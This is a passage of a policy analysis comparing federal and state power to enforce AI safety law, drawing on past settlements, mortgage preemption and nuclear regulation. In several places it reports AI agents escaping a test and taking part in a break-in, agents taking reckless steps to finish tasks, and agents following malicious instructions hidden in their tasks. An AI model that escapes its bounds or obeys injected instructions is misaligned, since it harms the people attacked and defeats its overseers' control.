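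The number of lawyers assigned to a single case gives a better idea of a state's capacity. California's complaint over the Hugging Face break-in names eight lawyers under the Attorney General, all from his office. The list leaves out investigators and technical experts, but eight is a small team for a case against a company that can hire several large law firms. Illinois named 17 lawyers who worked on its case against Meta.

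No state has as many lawyers as the federal government, but together the states probably have more who could work on a consumer case against an AI developer. If each of the 42 states that joined the June subpoena to OpenAI assigned three lawyers, they would have 126, compared with the FTC's 71 privacy staff. But a few states do most of the work in a joint case. The federal government clearly has more lawyers who prosecute hacking.

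### Who has the technical experts?

Lawyers need technical experts to help them judge, from thousands of pages of logs, whether a developer isolated its AI agents properly. The federal government's main source of this expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI tests models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models before release.

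CAISI can produce evidence that an attorney general's office could not easily produce itself. In 2025 it compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with leading American ones. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. If a developer had advertised such a model as resistant to attack, this kind of result could help an attorney general prove deception.

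But CAISI does not enforce the law. It cannot fine a company or stop a release, and it can see unreleased models only if developers cooperate. A state that wants CAISI's help may not get it, because federal agencies can usually refuse a state court's demand for their employees' testimony. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, Fox-Sowell reported. That is more than five times the FTC's direct budget for privacy work, but Congress would still have had to provide the money.

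The FTC has its own technologists, including 38 people who provide litigation technology and analysis for consumer cases. The Justice Department will need similar help to apply its December guidance on corporate use of AI. Stephen Weiss, who helps lead its AI task force, said in the department's announcement that companies should "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing." A prosecutor would need help from someone who understood the system to judge whether a company had done this well.

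New York is trying to build some of this expertise inside its attorney general's office. On November 17, Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. The unit will enforce the RAISE Act and help enforce laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, which chatbot features children can use, and who may share intimate images made with AI. It will also propose policies and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office. Its head, Cristy Phillips, was special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division.

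James has yet to show that the unit has enough engineers as well as lawyers for this long list of duties. New York's separate AI oversight office, which answers to the governor, is also new. It got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), little more than three months before the RAISE Act takes effect.

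Most states have fewer resources than New York. Fox-Sowell reported on a November survey of state technology officials, in which 75 percent called insufficient staffing a major challenge for their AI work and 56 percent had no dedicated AI budget. The survey mainly covers how state governments manage their own use of AI, so it is only indirect evidence about attorneys general. But an attorney general in a state with these shortages probably cannot borrow many experts from other departments.

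States can hire university researchers or consultants for a particular case. They may need few of these experts for a case about advertising, since an investigator can check, for example, whether ChatGPT's protections for teenagers were on. States need much more help to prove that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, so the federal government's lead in technical expertise matters most in those cases.

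### Who can get company records and classified information?

Federal and state governments can both demand a company's records before suing, but the federal government can enforce its demands more easily across the country. A federal grand jury in one state can order a company in another to produce documents, and the FBI can search the company's offices with a warrant. Attorneys general outside California may need a California court's help to get records from OpenAI, and Johnson reported that even California's attorney general accuses the company of stonewalling.

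SB 53 requires developers to send reports to California, so the state has records that most others lack. Federal agencies can also share some of what they have. The FTC can give confidential company records to state investigators who promise to protect them. It also runs a consumer complaint database that received more than 9.2 million reports in fiscal 2025 and has nearly 2,400 law enforcement users worldwide. Federal prosecutors have less freedom to share because grand jury evidence is secret, and they generally cannot give it to a state for a civil case.

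The federal government controls classified information, and a state attorney general has no general right to see it. This matters most for weapons. Anthropic, for example, has let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, test whether its models could reveal dangerous nuclear information. Few people outside the federal government would know which answers were dangerous. If a state sued over the same risk, the federal government could refuse to provide classified evidence or ask the judge to keep it out of court to protect national security.

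Most of the states' current claims do not depend on classified information. Arkansas can prove what OpenAI told parents about ChatGPT without it, and California could use OpenAI's own logs to show that the company's agents escaped. Classified information would help more with deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

### How states pool their resources

In a multistate action, a few attorneys general usually lead and divide the work. One office might question witnesses about a company's advertising while another studies its product design. The offices can share documents under a confidentiality agreement and split the cost of an expert witness. The other states contribute evidence and claims under their own laws.

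Small states can play a large role in an investigation when they work with other states. Vermont and Nebraska were among the eight states that led the investigation of Meta, along with California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Tennessee (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). A small office could not easily have investigated a company of Meta's size on its own.

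Attorneys general also have an AI task force, which Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah announced in 2025. They want it to develop basic safeguards for the industry and serve as a "standing forum" where states can coordinate, according to the legal news site Mondaq. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to take part. Their engineers can teach state lawyers things they do not know, but a state should be careful about relying on technical advice from a company it may sue.

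A joint case can weaken if the leading states disagree, since each attorney general can settle or continue alone. A company may also offer terms that suit most of the states but do little about a problem that one of them considers urgent.

### Should private lawyers get a share of the money?

States also hire private law firms for a contingent fee, which is a share of whatever the state recovers. Iowa did this before it sued OpenAI. The firm pays the early costs, so a state with a small budget can bring a case that may need millions of documents and several expert witnesses.

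A law firm that takes a share of the money the state recovers has a financial interest in how the state uses its power. The firm earns nothing from an order to test dangerous models on sealed computers, so it may prefer a large payment to better safety rules. Its fee can also leave less money for the public, and an attorney general can use these valuable contracts to reward political donors.

The tobacco cases gave critics good examples. In 1998, arbitrators awarded about $8.2 billion to the private lawyers who represented Florida, Mississippi and Texas. The tobacco companies paid those fees separately from the states' money, but they might have offered the states more if they had not had to pay the lawyers. Dan Morales, Texas's attorney general during the case, later went to prison for crimes that included trying to get part of the fees for a friend.

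Courts and legislatures have limited these arrangements without banning them. In 2010, the California Supreme Court let local governments use contingent fee lawyers in the lead paint case that became *ConAgra*, but only if government lawyers kept control of the important decisions, including whether to settle. The same year, Florida passed a law that lowers the percentage private lawyers can receive as the recovery grows and normally caps their total fee at $50 million. If Florida recovered $100 million, its private lawyers could receive at most $8.5 million.

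A cap protects the public's money, but the firm still prefers cash. A state could reduce that problem by paying the firm by the hour for work on safety rules and having its own staff negotiate them. California seems to have avoided the problem by using its own lawyers in its suit over the Hugging Face break-in, but a smaller state may have to choose between a contingent fee and no case.

### What the largest state settlements achieved

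States have used these methods against companies far larger than their own legal offices. The best-known results are the tobacco and opioid settlements and the 2026 settlement with Meta.

| | Tobacco | Opioids | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state suit | Mississippi, May 1994 | West Virginia against Purdue Pharma, 2001 | A group of states, October 2023 |
| Main settlement | November 1998, with four companies | July 2021, with three drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson | August 2026 |
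| Time between them | 4.5 years | 20 years, though most of the suits behind this settlement came after 2016 | 2 years and 10 months |
| Sum | About $206 billion over 25 years for 46 states | Up to $26 billion over 18 years | Up to $18 billion over 10 years |
| Main changes in conduct | No cartoon characters, most billboards or other marketing aimed at children | Distributors share data and stop suspicious orders; Johnson & Johnson stays out of the opioid business for 10 years | Time limits, night blocks and age checks for children |
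| What the states did not get | Federal regulation of tobacco, or a duty on states to spend the money on health | Action before hundreds of thousands of people had died | Permanent rules, or rules for other companies |

**Tobacco.** The four companies also had to close industry groups that had spread doubt about the dangers of smoking, and put millions of internal documents online. But the states had first negotiated a broader deal in 1997 that would have given the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. That deal needed Congress's approval and did not get it, and the agency did not gain that power until 2009.

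The settlement also did not require states to spend the money on preventing smoking, and they have typically spent only a few percent of it on prevention. Because the payments depend partly on cigarette sales, states lose money when people stop smoking. An AI settlement that paid a state a share of a developer's future revenue would create a similar conflict of interest.

The federal government did not do better. The Justice Department sued the tobacco companies in 1999, five years after Mississippi, and won a ruling in 2006 that they had deceived the public for decades. An appeals court had already rejected the department's demand for $280 billion of their past profits. The companies did not start publishing the corrections the judge ordered until 2017.

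West Virginia's early opioid suit ended in 2004 with a $10 million settlement, which did little to stop the spread of addiction. About 9,500 Americans died of opioid overdoses in 2001 and about 80,000 in 2021. By then, illegally made fentanyl caused most of the deaths, so better control of prescription drugs could prevent only some of them.

The states did learn from the tobacco settlement. The 2021 agreement requires them and their local governments to spend at least 85 percent of the money on dealing with the opioid crisis. Other companies settled later, which brought the total to more than $50 billion. Purdue's settlement took even longer, partly because the Supreme Court threw out its first bankruptcy plan in 2024.

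The case against Meta is the closest to the suits against OpenAI, because it also concerned children, addictive design and misleading claims about safety. It settled about a week into a federal trial. The settlement covered 47 states and was subject to the judge's approval, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026).

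Under the settlement described in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026), children can spend up to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, with forced pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes. Meta must block their feeds from midnight to 6 a.m., stop sending them notifications during school hours, and check users' ages more reliably. It must also hide "like" counts from teenagers and turn off beauty filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. An independent auditor will check for five years whether the changes work.

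Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser said these changes went "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order." He has an interest in praising his own settlement, but he is probably right. A judge who found that Meta had deceived parents might have ordered it to tell the truth and pay penalties without imposing a two-hour limit.

The payment will hurt Meta less than its size suggests. Illinois puts the total at up to $17.1 billion, and later reports put it at up to $18 billion. Either amount is close to Meta's average monthly revenue in 2025, when it took in $201 billion over the year, and the company has about 10 years to pay. The changes to its products could cost it more if children spend much less time on them.

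The time limits last only five years. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, the limits will tighten to one hour a day on each platform and last 10 years. This gives Meta a reason to press its competitors, and Levy reported that it quickly urged them to adopt similar measures. But the states could not bind companies they had not sued. In the Times Republican's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026), Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said that only Congress could make the protections permanent and apply them to every platform. She may be too pessimistic about the states, since several could pass similar laws, but those laws would face First Amendment challenges.

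The deal also did not end the suits brought by individuals and school districts. Florida, which had helped lead the investigation, did not join the settlement, and neither did Texas or New Mexico. *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier called it a "weak payoff attempt." The trial ended before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could testify or a jury could decide whether the company had broken the law.

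### Can a process that takes years keep up with AI?

The Meta case, the fastest of these, took almost three years from suit to settlement, after an investigation that began in 2021. If the eight October suits against OpenAI take as long, they will end in August 2029. By then OpenAI will probably have replaced the models in the complaints several times, so an order about how one model answers questions could be useless before it takes effect.

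Federal enforcement is not clearly faster than state enforcement. The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent. Amazon settled more than two years later, in September 2025, and agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. That case was about a subscription and its cancellation process, which are much easier to understand than an AI model.

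Slow cases can still be useful if they deal with practices that outlast a particular model. OpenAI will have to check users' ages, isolate dangerous tests and monitor its agents whatever its next model can do. The tobacco companies' internal documents also remained valuable to researchers long after the advertisements in the case had disappeared. If a suit made OpenAI's safety records public, legislators could use them to write better rules even if the models they covered were out of date.

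Companies may also change their products before a case ends. Meta introduced more restrictive accounts for teenagers in September 2024, less than a year after the states sued. OpenAI added protections for teenagers in August 2026, when 42 states were already investigating it. Parents, journalists and private plaintiffs were also pressing both companies, so the states were not solely responsible for these changes.

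An attorney general can act much sooner when the facts are simple or the company wants to cooperate. Texas reached its agreement with Pieces Technologies without filing a suit. Less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, 15 attorneys general told the company to preserve evidence. Such a letter protects evidence for a future case, but it does not require a company to stop a dangerous test.

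A state needs a temporary injunction for that. Florida asked for one and still appeared to be waiting for a ruling in early December, more than two months later.

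## Which tasks suit the federal government, and which suit the states?

Florida's motion would let one state judge decide whether OpenAI may build its next model, which people across the country would use. State courts much more often decide questions such as whether OpenAI misled Florida's parents about ChatGPT. The federal government is better placed to test models and deal with weapons risks, and the states are better placed to deal with deceptive claims and harm to children. Both levels of government need to handle incident reports and break-ins that cross state lines.

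### The case for federal control

President Trump is the most prominent advocate of federal control. In November 2025 he wrote that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Growth Engine" and called for "one Federal Standard," according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Carrier Management (2025) reported that OpenAI and other technology companies were also pressing for national standards.

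One argument for federal control is that the harms cross state lines. An AI agent that escapes from a test in San Francisco can attack a hospital in Ohio. California gets most of the jobs and tax revenue from a risky test, but people everywhere share the danger, so California may allow more risk than the country as a whole would want.

States have been similarly lax about river pollution that flows to their neighbors. Under the Clean Water Act, the federal government can authorize a state to run its own pollution permit system. Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, estimated that water quality was 4 percent worse downstream of states with this authority, at a cost of about $17 million a year. The effect is modest, and a river carries pollution away from the state, whereas an escaped AI agent could also attack computers in California.

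A federal floor would solve this problem without taking power from the states, so the argument gives little support to banning stricter state rules.

Advocates of federal control also argue that conflicting rules are expensive. The October suits against OpenAI show how a conflict could arise. In *A view from DC*, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes that the eight states want injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI meets specific safeguards. Eight judges could each require different safeguards, and OpenAI could not easily train a separate model for each state.

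Most estimates of what such conflicts cost come from laws on other subjects. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated in 2022 that 50 separate state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses about $98 billion to $112 billion a year. That estimate is a poor guide to the cost of AI safety laws, because privacy laws can apply to any business that keeps customer records, while the main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to the largest frontier developers.

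The state AI safety laws passed so far also conflict less than Trump suggests. California and New York require nearly identical safety plans, and a developer that meets New York's shorter deadline for reporting an incident will usually meet California's too. Future state AI laws may split along party lines, in which case developers could face something closer to two sets of rules than 50. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025), a study of 602 policies that spread among the states over seven decades, found that party alignment has been the best predictor of which states copy each other since 2000.

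Another argument for federal regulation is that the federal government has most of the technical experts and nearly all the classified information. This is a strong reason for federal officials to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It is a weaker reason to let them decide how to respond to the results, because an agency can understand a danger and still lack the power or the will to stop it. Federal expertise also matters little in most consumer cases.

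Finally, advocates of federal control say that one state should not govern the nation. In his December 2025 order, Trump complained that state laws sometimes regulate beyond state borders. The complaint applies most obviously to California, which has gone the farthest in regulating AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). About 39 million people live there, less than 12 percent of the country. Other Americans cannot vote for the California legislators whose rules may shape the models they use.

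People outside California can't vote for its lawmakers, but they can vote for members of Congress, who can override California's rules if they agree on something better. Until Congress does so, the alternative is usually to let the companies decide, and the public doesn't elect their executives either. The objection is also much stronger against a court order to stop training a model than against a law like SB 53, which mainly makes developers publish and report information that people in every state can benefit from.

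### The case for the states

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, helped lead 36 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in November 2025 and warned of "disastrous consequences" if nobody regulated AI. James said that every state "should be able to enact and enforce its own AI regulations," Carrier Management reported.

Supporters of state regulation mainly argue that states act when Washington does not. State AG Report's *Bipartisan AGs* reports that attorneys general had already used this argument against the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, saying the moratorium would leave AI largely unregulated while Congress failed to act. So far they have been right. By December 2026, two states had safety laws that either already applied to frontier developers or would within weeks, while Congress was still discussing proposals.

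States that act first can also make mistakes. Colorado, for example, repealed its law on AI discrimination before it took effect. The federal government has also taken some action, since the FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day the eight states sued. But the FTC was gathering evidence under a 1914 law, so its demands are a better example of federal enforcement than of new federal rules.

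The states can also try different rules and learn from the results. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in 1932 that a state could serve as a "laboratory" for experiments without risk to the rest of the country. This works only if legislators copy the policies that succeed. DellaVigna and Kim found that from 1950 to 2000, states mostly copied their neighbors and states whose voters had similar preferences, which is consistent with learning. Party has mattered more since then, which suggests that legislators may now pay more attention to which party passed a law than to how well it worked.

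Another problem is that the laboratory argument suits rules about how companies offer chatbots much better than rules about how they build models. If Utah required chatbots to make teenagers take a break every hour and Nevada did not, researchers could compare teenagers in the two states. They could not make that comparison for a rule about training, because people in both states would use the same model. An experiment with training rules can also put other states at risk, and Brandeis argued for experiments that would not.

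Supporters of state power also say that many enforcers are harder to capture than one. A regulator is captured when it starts to serve the companies it is supposed to control. An AI developer might win over a single federal agency by lobbying it or promising its officials jobs, but it would have trouble doing this with 50 attorneys general from both parties.

Banking offers some support for this argument. National banks pay fees that fund their federal regulator, so the agency has a reason to attract more of them. Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010) warn in *The Preemption Effect* that regulators may hesitate to set strict standards when banks can switch to a more lenient one. An AI developer cannot choose its federal regulator, but it can move to another state or threaten to.

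State officials can be lenient too. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining some state banks, so economists can compare their ratings of the same bank. Among state banks that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also supervises, the federal agency made 65 percent of the downgrades and the states 35 percent, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* Banks were also more likely to fail where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones. The researchers found no sign that state supervisors hoped for jobs at the banks. The states seem to have given more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources.

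State supervisors objected that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, which also supervises banks. The concern is reasonable, but it does not invalidate a comparison of ratings for the same banks. The finding is a reason to worry about California, where AI companies provide many jobs. It matters less for Arkansas or Idaho, which have no leading AI developer to protect.

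The last argument for the states is that their general laws already apply. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Arizona, in its complaint against OpenAI, alleges that ChatGPT gives unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice, in addition to making claims about safety and children. States have licensed doctors and lawyers for more than a century, so they have far more experience with that problem than any federal agency that deals with AI.

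But general laws give developers little guidance. Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act, for example, has no instructions for isolating a cyberattack test. The existence of these laws is a strong argument against displacing them, but it does not show that states can do without specific safety rules or that states should write those rules.

### What 26 attorneys general asked Congress to do

Some of the officials who defend state power most strongly also want the federal government to do more. On September 24, 2026, the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa sent congressional leaders a letter asking them to regulate AI immediately. Most of the signers were Democrats, though Oklahoma's attorney general is a Republican. Florida and Texas did not sign, and of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October, only Arizona did.

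The attorneys general wrote that they were using existing state laws against AI developers but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters," according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026). They cited the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. They also blamed companies' use of reinforcement learning to train AI agents, in which a developer rewards a model for achieving its goal and penalizes it for failing. They said this training leads models to take reckless steps to finish a task.

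Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists what they wanted in any federal law:

- Federal oversight of safety tests and standards, led by experts in model safety.
- A uniform, government-led response to incidents, with public findings.
- Experienced leaders who can make safety decisions without having to maximize profit.
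- International cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence.
- No preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules.

Attorneys general have an obvious interest in the last demand, which would protect and expand their power. Their support for federal testing is more persuasive because it would give an important job to someone else. They probably had little choice but to leave international cooperation to the federal government, because the Constitution forbids states to make treaties.

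The two powers in the last demand would benefit states differently. If Congress did not preempt state law, California could keep SB 53 and New York could keep the RAISE Act. Authority to enforce the federal rules would matter more to a state such as New Mexico, which signed the letter but has no comparable law. None of the three main proposals before Congress in December appears to grant that authority.

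In *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026), Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, compared AI with aircraft and aspirin, which the federal government already regulates. The aircraft comparison supports federal testing, but it fits poorly with his wish to keep state rules too, because federal law leaves the states very little say over how airlines fly and maintain their planes.

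Some advocacy groups also want federal rules without preemption. A coalition opposed the draft Great American AI Act in 2026 even though it supported the draft's federal standards and its transparency requirements for the largest developers. The coalition argued that Congress could pass those measures "on their own merits," according to Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. Congress can legally do this, but it may be harder politically because companies that accept federal rules often want relief from state rules in return.

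### What happened when national banks no longer had to follow state lending laws

Mortgage lending provides some of the best evidence of preemption's effects, because a federal agency exempted some lenders from state law but not their competitors.

A 1994 federal law restricted abusive terms in very expensive home loans, but its thresholds were so high that it covered only about 1 percent of subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit. North Carolina passed a stronger law in 1999, and by January 2007 twenty states and the District of Columbia had one. These predatory lending laws typically limited fees and the penalties for repaying a loan early. Some also required lenders to check whether the borrower could afford the payments.

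In early 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage terms. Independent mortgage companies still had to follow those laws. Researchers could therefore compare exempt and non-exempt lenders in the same states, before and after the change.

Ding and colleagues tested whether exempt loans defaulted more often. They studied about 1.1 million mortgages from 2002 to 2006 and checked which borrowers fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. They compared national banks' loans in states with strong lending laws with national banks' loans elsewhere, and measured how the gap in defaults changed after the exemption. To account for other changes in the market, they divided that change by the corresponding change among independent mortgage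 companies.

Among fixed-rate refinancing loans made before the exemption, the odds that a national bank's borrower would default were 35 percent lower in states with strong laws than in other states. For loans made after the exemption, the odds were only 14 percent lower. The ratio of the odds in strong-law states to the odds elsewhere therefore rose from about 0.65 to 0.86, or roughly 32 percent. For independent companies, the same ratio rose by about 10 percent. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives 1.20, so the exemption was associated with a 20 percent increase in the odds of default.

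The results for other loans were much weaker. For adjustable-rate refinancing, the increase was about 1 percent for loans from 2004, and there was no increase for loans from 2005 and 2006. There was no clear effect on loans for buying a home, possibly because many state laws placed fewer limits on them.

The researchers later published a revised version in an academic journal. *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012) again found that default risk rose more among exempt loans. But the result was now most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing, which had shown almost no effect in 2010. This change is a good reason not to treat the 20 percent figure as precise.

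The data had other limits. They covered only riskier mortgages that lenders had sold to investors and that were still active in December 2006, so they missed loans that had already ended in foreclosure. California accounted for nearly a quarter of the loans in the wider dataset. The method also assumed that the two kinds of lender would have kept the same relative risk if the OCC had done nothing. A program for state attorneys general at Columbia Law School funded the 2010 version, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010). That funding makes confirmation by other researchers more valuable, though it does not make the result wrong.

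*Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) examined about 7 million loans from 2002 to 2005. It compared lenders in the same county and month, which reduces the risk of mistaking a local housing boom for an effect of the exemption. After the exemption, national banks in states with strong lending laws became about 15 percent more likely than other lenders to include a penalty for early repayment. About 32 percent of all loans in this comparison had one.

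These penalties can trap borrowers in expensive loans. The banks also made them last about four months longer and lent to people with lower credit scores. When the researchers added states without strong lending laws as another comparison, the drop in credit scores shrank from about 41 points to 10. The increase in penalties shrank too but remained significant. The data did not include the size of the penalties or the fees borrowers paid.

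Competitors that still had to obey state law also took more risks. They could not copy every change the banks made, so they used risky features that state law allowed. For example, they became about 7 percent more likely to offer adjustable-rate loans and 4 to 5 percent more likely to offer loans that let borrowers postpone repaying the principal. This happened mainly in counties where national banks had a large share of the market. *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), the published version, also finds the increase in penalties and the response by competitors.

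That response suggests Ding and colleagues may have underestimated the harm. They used independent mortgage companies to estimate what would have happened without the exemption, but the exemption had probably made some of those companies' loans riskier too.

The exemption had benefits at first. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2015) compared counties where national banks had a very large share of lending with counties where they had a very small one. In states with strong lending laws, the exemption increased annual lending by 11 to 15 percent, and house prices and local employment rose with it. Late payments fell by about 30 percent during the boom, perhaps because people in trouble could borrow more, so the exemption might have looked like a success in 2006. Late payments then rose by a similar amount in the recession.

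In 2010, Congress made it harder for the OCC to override state consumer laws, ended the exemption for banks' subsidiaries, and created a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to protect borrowers. It also let state attorneys general enforce that agency's rules against national banks. The 26 attorneys general want a similar arrangement for AI.

The mortgage evidence is strongest against a moratorium, which would remove state AI rules without replacing them. The OCC did something similar in 2004 when it freed banks from strict state mortgage laws and left them with much weaker federal ones. The evidence is less relevant to a plan to replace state laws with strict federal rules, because nobody tried that with mortgages at the time.

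A bank can easily offer one loan in North Carolina and another in Virginia. A developer can easily vary a chatbot's features by state too, but not the training of the model behind it. The mortgage comparison is therefore better evidence for keeping state rules on chatbots than for letting every state regulate training.

### Why nuclear safety is different

Nuclear power is the best example of a dangerous technology that works under exclusive federal safety rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor and keeps inspectors at each operating plant. States may not add their own safety rules. Minnesota tried to set stricter limits on radioactive releases from a plant at Monticello, but a federal appeals court struck them down in 1971, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1972.

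This arrangement makes sense for nuclear power because a serious accident could spread radiation across several states, judging a reactor's safety takes rare technical skills, and reactors use materials and knowledge that can help a country make weapons. The most dangerous AI models have similar features, so the comparison supports federal control over tests for weapons risks.

Congress barred states from regulating the safety of nuclear plants, but in return it built a federal licensing system. If Congress copied only the ban on state rules for AI, developers would be protected from state regulation without having to pass federal inspections. Neither the 2025 moratorium nor Trump's executive order would have created a federal AI regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

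A single federal regulator can also have conflicting duties. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the agency in 1974, after critics argued that it was too close to the industry. The December proposals in Congress would all put an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, where it could have the same conflict because the department's main purpose is to help American business.

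Federal control over nuclear safety is not fully exclusive. Karen Silkwood worked at a nuclear fuel plant in Oklahoma, and plutonium contaminated her and her apartment. After she died in a car crash, her estate sued the plant's owner under state law, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages. In 1984 the Supreme Court held by 5 to 4 that federal safety law did not bar such an award. Most states have also agreed with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate some less dangerous radioactive materials themselves, such as those in hospitals.

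A general-purpose AI model has many more uses than a reactor. The same model might explain how to make a nerve agent, flatter a lonely teenager and give a pensioner bad tax advice. Congress could put the weapons risk under exclusive federal control and leave the other two risks to the states. If Congress instead gave one federal agency exclusive control over everything the model does, the teenager's parents could lose the protection of state consumer law because of a weapons risk unrelated to their complaint.

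### Comparing six tasks

The choice is hardest for incident reports and for intrusions across state lines. A single national form and deadline for reports would save time during an attack, when a company's engineers should be stopping the agents instead of comparing state laws. But if only one federal agency received the reports, it could ignore them or keep them secret. Congress could avoid both problems by requiring developers to send the same report to the federal government and to the states where they operate.

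Federal prosecutors are the natural choice when someone deliberately uses an AI agent to break into computers. But they must prove intent, so they can do much less when a developer loses control of its own test. The developer's home state can partly make up for this today by bringing a civil suit. If Congress made developers liable for unintended attacks, as the SAFE AI Act would, federal officials and victims would depend much less on that state's attorney general.

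The federal government has an advantage in testing AI models before release only if Congress gives an agency the power to require tests and act on the results. Until then, state laws impose the only binding duties specific to frontier safety, and overriding them would leave developers free to set their own limits.

| Task | Who should lead | Main reason | What the other level should do |
|---|---|---|---|
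| Testing before release | Federal government, once it has binding authority | One model serves the whole country, and federal testers have more expertise and can use classified information | States keep their safety laws until federal rules are in force, and can help enforce those rules |
| Incident reporting | Both | One form and deadline would reduce confusion, but a single recipient could ignore a report | The federal government sets the minimum and shares reports; states can investigate and sue |
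| Deceptive claims | States | Their laws already apply, and most can collect penalties for a first violation | The FTC brings national cases and shares evidence |
| Harm to children | States | Companies can adjust age checks and chatbot features by state, and local courts can judge the harm | Congress sets minimum protections for children in states that do little |
| Intrusions across state lines | Federal government for deliberate attacks; the developer's home state for careless tests, until Congress closes the gap | Federal investigators can work across borders, but federal hacking law requires intent | States where victims live preserve evidence and sue where their courts have power over the developer |
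| Weapons risks | Federal government, with almost exclusive control | Few people outside it can see the classified information needed to judge the danger | States report warning signs and can still sue over false safety claims that they can prove without classified evidence |
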